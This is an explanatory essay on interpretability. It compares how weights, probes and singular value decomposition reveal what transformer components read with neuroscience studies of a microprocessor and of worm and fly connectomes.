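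A variable in the stream has no effect only if no later component reads it. Suppose the stream has 768 numbers, and each layer has twelve heads that each compute 64 weighted sums to obtain the content they copy. The content one head copies can then depend on at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, but the twelve heads together could read all of them. With several layers still to come, probably few directions have exactly no effect, though many may have a very small one, like z when the last weight was 0.9. This is only a counting argument, and training could still leave some directions unread.

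What a component reads also depends on the input. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the attention step as

Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z))

where Z is the stream and Norm rescales it before the heads read it. One common method divides every number by the root mean square of the whole list. Apply this to the three units with the original weights and a = b = 1. When z is 0, the activations are (1, 1, 1), their root mean square is 1, and the next layer receives 1 and 2. When z is 3, the activations are (1, 4, −2), their root mean square is 2.65, and the next layer receives 0.38 and 0.76. The weights still ignore the direction (0, 1, −1), but z now shrinks everything the layer reads.

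Thresholds have a similar effect. If a unit computes 1.9b + 0.1z and outputs zero when the result is negative, a small change in z affects its output when b is 1 but not when b is −1. An attention head uses some weights to choose which words to attend to and others to determine what it copies from them, so a variable may change where the head attends without being copied. Researchers therefore have to combine a component's weights with the activations to find out what it reads from a given input.

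### Probes made from the network's own weights

One way to use the downstream weights is to train a probe on Wx, the sums the next layer receives, instead of on the activations x. With the original weights in the three-unit example, this probe would correctly fail to find z. But it can still decode information from Wx that later layers don't use. With the altered weights and a equal to b, it would recover z exactly, even if no later layer performed the necessary subtraction.

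Researchers can avoid training the probe at all by taking its weights from the component that reads the stream. A method called singular value decomposition splits the matrix M, which converts what an attention head reads into what it writes, into simple parts:

M = g₁u₁v₁ᵀ + g₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each part, the head computes u·x, multiplies it by the strength g, and writes the result along v. So u·x is a linear probe whose weights the network itself uses. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) finds these directions in the heads of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, without using pictures.

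The same decomposition can reveal connections between distant layers. If an earlier head writes along a direction that a later head reads, the earlier head may be passing information to the later one. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used the weights alone to predict several interactions between heads that researchers had already described. They also found that these channels had few dimensions, and that a model copied the right item from a text less reliably when the channel had to carry many items. This link to the model's mistakes is better evidence that the model uses the channels than matching weights alone.

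A single head can have several functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports separate directions within one head for distinguishing meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence. Removing the whole head would disrupt all three functions, so it has the same drawback as silencing a brain area.

The weights show which direction a head reads, but not what that direction stands for. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses text to interpret such directions. It takes the three strongest directions from each of four matrices per head and treats each direction and its opposite as separate features, which gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. It searches five million tokens (words or parts of words) for the 16 examples that activate each feature most, and automatically generates an explanation from them. It tests each explanation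 on 28 examples, so an explanation that does well could still be wrong about other text.

Researchers still have to change the activity along a direction to confirm that it matters, and this change can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

### A microprocessor with no unknown connections

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had its complete wiring and a simulation that gave the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

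They first "lesioned" each transistor by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first image. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, none failed for 1,565, and exactly one failed for 186. Those 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

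A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording knew that none of their five examples was directly related to brightness. They think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

They also tried to infer connections by testing whether the past activity of one part of the chip helped predict another's activity. This method, called Granger causality, correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall it failed to detect that the accumulator also affects the registers. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but finding them revealed little about how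 it processes information.

The study is a better test of these analyses than of what the wiring can reveal. Jonas and Kording did not choose a variable and trace it through the circuit, as an engineer could have done. They acknowledge that the lesions would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. Full access makes it easy to change a number in a register and see whether the picture changes, but it is harder to work out that the chip has registers in the first place. Their analyses did not recover that kind of organisation.

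### Wiring diagrams without weights

A connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, gives much less information than the weights of an artificial network. In the three-unit example, it would show that units 2 and 3 both contribute to the second sum, but not whether the weights are (0, 1, 1), in which case z cancels out, or (0, 1, −1), in which case b cancels out and the sum is 2z. The review *Connectomes* explains that in simulations, the signs of connections have to come from predictions about neurotransmitters, and their strengths from assumptions about how strength relates to the number of synapses.

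The worm *C. elegans* has the most mature connectome, which He and colleagues cite as an example of a map that was not enough to explain behaviour. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared this connectome with the signals that travel between neurons. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded calcium activity in the others. Their recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those possible in the head. They chose stimuli that produced responses about as large as those to natural odours.

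By a strict statistical test, 6 per cent of the pairs of neurons were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, directly or through intermediate neurons. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram were functionally unconnected. A model based on the wiring predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Fitting the signs and strengths of the connections to the measurements improved the model, but agreement was still poor.

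One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that diffuse to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based model predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that largely lacked this kind of signalling, the responses were weak or absent. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. An ordinary artificial network has no such route, so its weights can account for every effect of one unit on another. The worms were also immobilised, so the experiment could show where signals go but not which signals the animals use to guide their movements.

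Wiring can be much more informative when researchers also know what a circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of 45,669 neurons with about 1.5 million connections taken from the fly's visual system. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They trained the model to detect motion in films, without recordings of neural activity.

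The model's predictions agreed with experimental measurements from 26 studies. Across the ten best versions, the median prediction of whether a cell type prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 types whose preference was known from experiments. A model with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted these preferences well, but predicting which directions of motion the neurons prefer required both the wiring and the training.

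Even together, they did not always determine how the circuit works. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. Across 50 trained versions of the model, T4c neurons preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. These three groups had similar average errors on the motion task (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357). In the versions where T4c preferred downward motion, two types of input neuron had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording from T4c alone would therefore be enough to identify the versions with the right inputs.

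In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) develop a general theory of this uncertainty. They consider a "student" network that has the same connections as a "teacher" network, but its neurons and synapses have different properties. Training the student to do the teacher's task often fails to reproduce the teacher's activity. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons as well can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

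Lappalainen and colleagues measured how much it helps to know connection strengths as well as the wiring. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the task and the wiring. When each network had only 10 per cent of its possible connections, the reconstructed responses had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80 per cent of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. The wiring alone may therefore be a good guide to activity in sparsely connected circuits, but densely connected ones require something closer to the actual weights.

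Researchers can also use a connectome to predict what a circuit reads before anyone records from it. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred that six cell types in the fly encode the orientation of what it sees. Some of them connect to neurons that project to the central brain, so later stages could plausibly use orientation. Experimenters still have to test the prediction. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* combines wiring with a method for estimating the causal effect of one neuron on another, even when something unrecorded influences both. Earlier studies had found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, but in this paper's model, activity in one small circuit has little effect outside it. The paper calls for experiments that perturb neurons to measure how far signals travel.

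### What the weights leave open

Even with every weight, researchers may disagree about how to describe the information a network uses. Suppose a layer reads two variables, the brightness of the left half of a picture, a, and of the right half, b, with equal strength. We could also say it reads the overall brightness, a + b, and the difference between the halves, a − b. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine which description is right, because when two directions have the same strength, any rotated pair is equally valid. If a unit in a later layer responds whenever a exceeds a threshold, whatever b is, then "brightness on the left" is the simpler description of what that unit uses. But another unit may apply a threshold to a − b, and for that unit the difference between the halves is the simpler description.

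Naming directions raises the problem of cross-cut categories again. A researcher can test rival names on millions of pictures, but often none will fit perfectly. She may have to choose between a short description that is right for 95 per cent of inputs and a complicated one that is right for 99 per cent. The formula for the weighted sum is right for every input but, like a list of the chip's transistors, explains very little.

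The other open question is how large an effect must be to count as use. Randi and colleagues classified pairs of neurons as connected, unconnected or undecided by the size and reliability of the responses. In a network that gives identical results every time, any effect measured on a given input is perfectly reliable, however small. Almost everything in a transformer's stream would therefore count as used under a test of reliability.

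Researchers need some other standard, such as whether changing a variable has more effect than an equally large change in a random direction, or how often changing the variable alters the network's answer. Suppose changing z by one unit lowers the score of the highest-scoring answer by 0.1 and leaves the other scores alone. If the second-best answer is within 0.1 of the best on 3 per cent of inputs, the change can alter at most 3 per cent of answers. A researcher could reasonably ignore z when explaining the network's overall accuracy, but not if the network's answers must never depend on z.
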